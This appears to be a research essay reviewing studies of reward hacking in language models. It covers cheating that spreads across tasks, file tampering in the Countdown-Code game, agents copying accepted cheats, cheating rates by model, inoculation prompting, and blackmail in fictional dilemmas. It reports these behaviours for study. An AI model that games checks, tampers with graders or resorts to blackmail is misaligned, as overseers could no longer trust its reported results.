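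The late version of o3 had a motive only in the limited sense that its beliefs about reward guided what it did. It behaved very differently with a different belief, so the result is more than a simple link between a task and a response. But the result doesn't make the model a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because on the promise test it could earn the supposed reward by finishing the task and never had to choose between the reward and the task. Højmark and colleagues' measure also can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for some further purpose.

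Games give weaker evidence of the same kind. In *Principled interpretability of reward hacking*, researchers had GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro play noughts and crosses and chess against a computer. The models cheated less when they had a workable alternative. They seem to have weighed their options, although they could instead have learned separate habits for easy and hard positions.

### Gaming that spreads to other tasks

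*School of Reward Hacks* and Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking*, two sets of experiments from 2025, found that learned gaming spread to other kinds of bad behaviour. If rewards only strengthened narrow habits, a model that learned to game one kind of test would game only that kind. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that Anthropic found a similar spread again in August 2026.

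In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied how gaming starts and spreads in small open models. The task is an arithmetic game. Given 2, 5 and 6 and a target of 16, for example, the model has to write an expression such as $2 \times 5 + 6$. A program checks the answer, but the model can also pass by tampering with the files. The researchers rewarded every pass and separately recorded whether the model had solved the problem.

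Only two of eight models learned to cheat from these rewards alone. The researchers then had the others imitate about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before the rewards began. They had kept every solution that passed, including the fewer than 200 (roughly 1.2%) that cheated. Several models now learned to cheat during the reward stage. One with 7 billion parameters, which had previously got better at the real game, ended up cheating on 96% of problems. Llama 3.1, at a similar size, still hardly cheated. The cheating also carried over to ordinary programming tests.

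This supports the idea that rewards amplify tendencies a model already has, though that idea doesn't require the model to have a motive. The 7-billion-parameter model nearly always cheated in the same way, while a smaller model that had learned from rewards alone cheated in a different way. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the imitated examples taught a particular method of cheating as well as a general tendency to cheat.

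Learning to game tasks also does not always lead to broader misbehaviour. An appendix to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two OpenAI models that had learned to game coding tasks. Both scored 0% on the main test of broader misbehaviour. In one of them, GPT-4o, the test still produced more of the internal activity that the researchers associate with a "toxic persona". This suggests that gaming may also spread because a model learns to write as the sort of character who cheats, without expecting any reward for it.

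Agents can also pick up cheating without training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which AI agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. Of the agents that saw a cheat that a reviewer had accepted, 94% cheated. The same models rarely cheated when working alone. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

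In another comparison, Vaid changed only the label on the cheat. Nearly all the agents copied a cheat marked as accepted, and most copied one marked as rejected. The label therefore affected copying, as it would if the agents were trying to satisfy the reviewer. But an agent with only that aim would have had little reason to copy a rejected cheat. Simple imitation probably explains a good part of the spread. These experiments did not change the models' parameters.

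Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* compares the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. InternetUA gives the figures for the Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 models.

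| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is almost 80 times the lowest, and even Google's three models range from 8% to 63%. Developers of models like these rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so it doesn't make frequent cheating unavoidable. But we can't tell from the rates why a model cheats or refrains. A model might cheat rarely because it cares about the task, because it was trained not to cheat, or because it recognises that somebody is checking.

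Results also depend on the test. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs on its cybersecurity tests and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When the institute questioned models afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

### The same behaviour with a different explanation

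If a reward can act as a message, changing the explanation that comes with it should change what a model learns. Researchers have tested something close to this with *inoculation prompting*. In the training prompt, they tell the model to produce the unwanted behaviour or that the behaviour is acceptable, then leave that line out when they test the model. In the 2025 experiments on gaming, changing only this framing changed how far the gaming spread to other behaviour. Højmark and colleagues describe the remedy as partial and say it can still have unwanted effects on the model's behaviour elsewhere.

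The inoculation results resemble those of experiments in which informative praise raised children's later interest in a task and pressuring praise lowered it. In both cases, the framing of a reward affected behaviour after the reward had stopped. This comparison is an inference from two separate lines of research, and it is incomplete because researchers measured whether children still chose the task in the praise experiments and whether models misbehaved in the inoculation experiments.

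Inoculation can also be explained without a message. Suppose gaming is a single choice that the model makes with probability $p$. When training strengthens that choice, it raises the underlying score in proportion to $1-p$. If the model would game 5% of the time with the ordinary prompt and 90% of the time with a prompt that asks for gaming, $1-p$ is 0.95 with the first prompt and 0.10 with the second.

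| Training prompt | Chance of gaming | Push towards gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5% | 0.95 |
| Asks for gaming | 90% | 0.10 |

The second update is about a tenth as large because the prompt already accounts for most of the behaviour, leaving less for training to change. The model may also associate the behaviour with the extra line, which is missing later. A child who hears controlling praise presumably infers something about the adult. A model may make a similar inference, but even if it didn't, the smaller update would make the behaviour spread less.

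*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) found that a model can learn to game more even when all its training examples have honest outcomes. The researchers generated examples with a prompt that encouraged gaming, removed those with gamed outcomes, and trained the model on the rest without that prompt. Rewards for dishonest results can't explain the increase, so the likelier cause is the reasoning in the remaining examples, which could discuss gaming at length before ending honestly. This is one of the better arguments for checking the reasoning steps in training data as well as the outcomes.

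Reasons can also improve behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which an AI could reach its goal unethically, such as by blackmail. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often it then misbehaved on three tests.

| Training examples | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
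| An AI behaves well and explains its values | About 3% |
| The same, with almost three times as much text | About 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | About 1% |

In the second and third rows, the AI does the right thing in every example. Adding good reasons made far more difference than the right actions alone had. The result was similar when the sets were the same size. The reasons are the explanations the AI gives openly, because the researchers had turned off its separate reasoning trace.

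The advice examples in the last row contained about one twenty-eighth as much text as the set above them. They also looked much less like the tests, because the person faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. The model trained on them also did best on a broader audit of its behaviour, which is closer to a transfer test. Training on cases like the test risked fixing the measured behaviour without fixing much else. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on such cases and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. The quality of the advice also mattered. When the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

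These experiments mostly used imitation, so they provide little evidence about what rewards do to a model's motives. But they suggest that a model learns more than the action in an example, and that the reasons accompanying the action affect where else it appears.

### Whether there is an interest to displace

Crowding out also requires an interest that exists without the reward. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) looked for one by asking five models to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. The models gave high ratings to many coding tasks and low ones to tedious tasks such as counting to a billion. When asked again, they gave similar ratings, with an average correlation of 0.88.

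When a model had to choose between two tasks in a separate conversation, it also tended to choose the one it had rated higher. When it made the same choice twice, the chosen task was rated about 12 points higher on average. The ratings also correlated with how well the model did, as judged by another language model, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.41. Nahum and colleagues conclude that models behave as if they have motivation, and stress that this implies nothing about inner experience.

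The choices are the strongest part of this evidence, because they resemble the free-time tests that psychologists used with children. But the ratings have simpler explanations. The type of task accounted for 68% of the variation in them, and a model could have learned from human writing which types of task people find dull. Ratings of mastery and fear were also closely correlated with ratings of motivation, so a model may report more motivation for tasks it does well. That would produce the link between motivation and performance whether or not motivation improved performance. Even the strongest correlation between the two accounts for only about 17% of the variation in performance. The five models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are also old.

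Nahum and colleagues then added a sentence before some of the tasks. Promising $1,000 for success raised the models' reported motivation and made them more likely to choose the task, but such encouragement didn't reliably improve their work. The models wrote less and did worse when told that the task was probably too hard and that there was "no point in trying hard". That sentence comes close to an instruction not to try, so a model that simply follows instructions would respond the same way.

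Both sentences acted as messages, since the models changed their choices in response to them. The promise of money also resembled a child's expected certificate more than the reward in RLVR does, because it came before the task and was visible to the model. But the experiment didn't test crowding out, which is about what happens when the reward ends. To test that, researchers would have to find a task that a model tends to choose without a reward, offer a reward for it, withdraw the offer, and check whether the model then chose the task less often than a copy that never had the offer. Even a positive result could come from imitation, because models' training data describes people who lose interest in this way.

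Training offers a better test, because a reward's effect as an update should differ from its effect as a message. If rewards only strengthen behaviour, a model that has earned rewards for a task should choose it more often afterwards, even if it believes that nobody is grading it. If the reward has displaced an earlier inclination, a model that believes nobody is grading it should choose the task less often than it did before training. Højmark and colleagues' invented documents could give the model this belief. They have already shown with a late version of o3 that a model's behaviour can come to depend on what it thinks the grader rewards, but they didn't measure whether the model liked anything less as a result.
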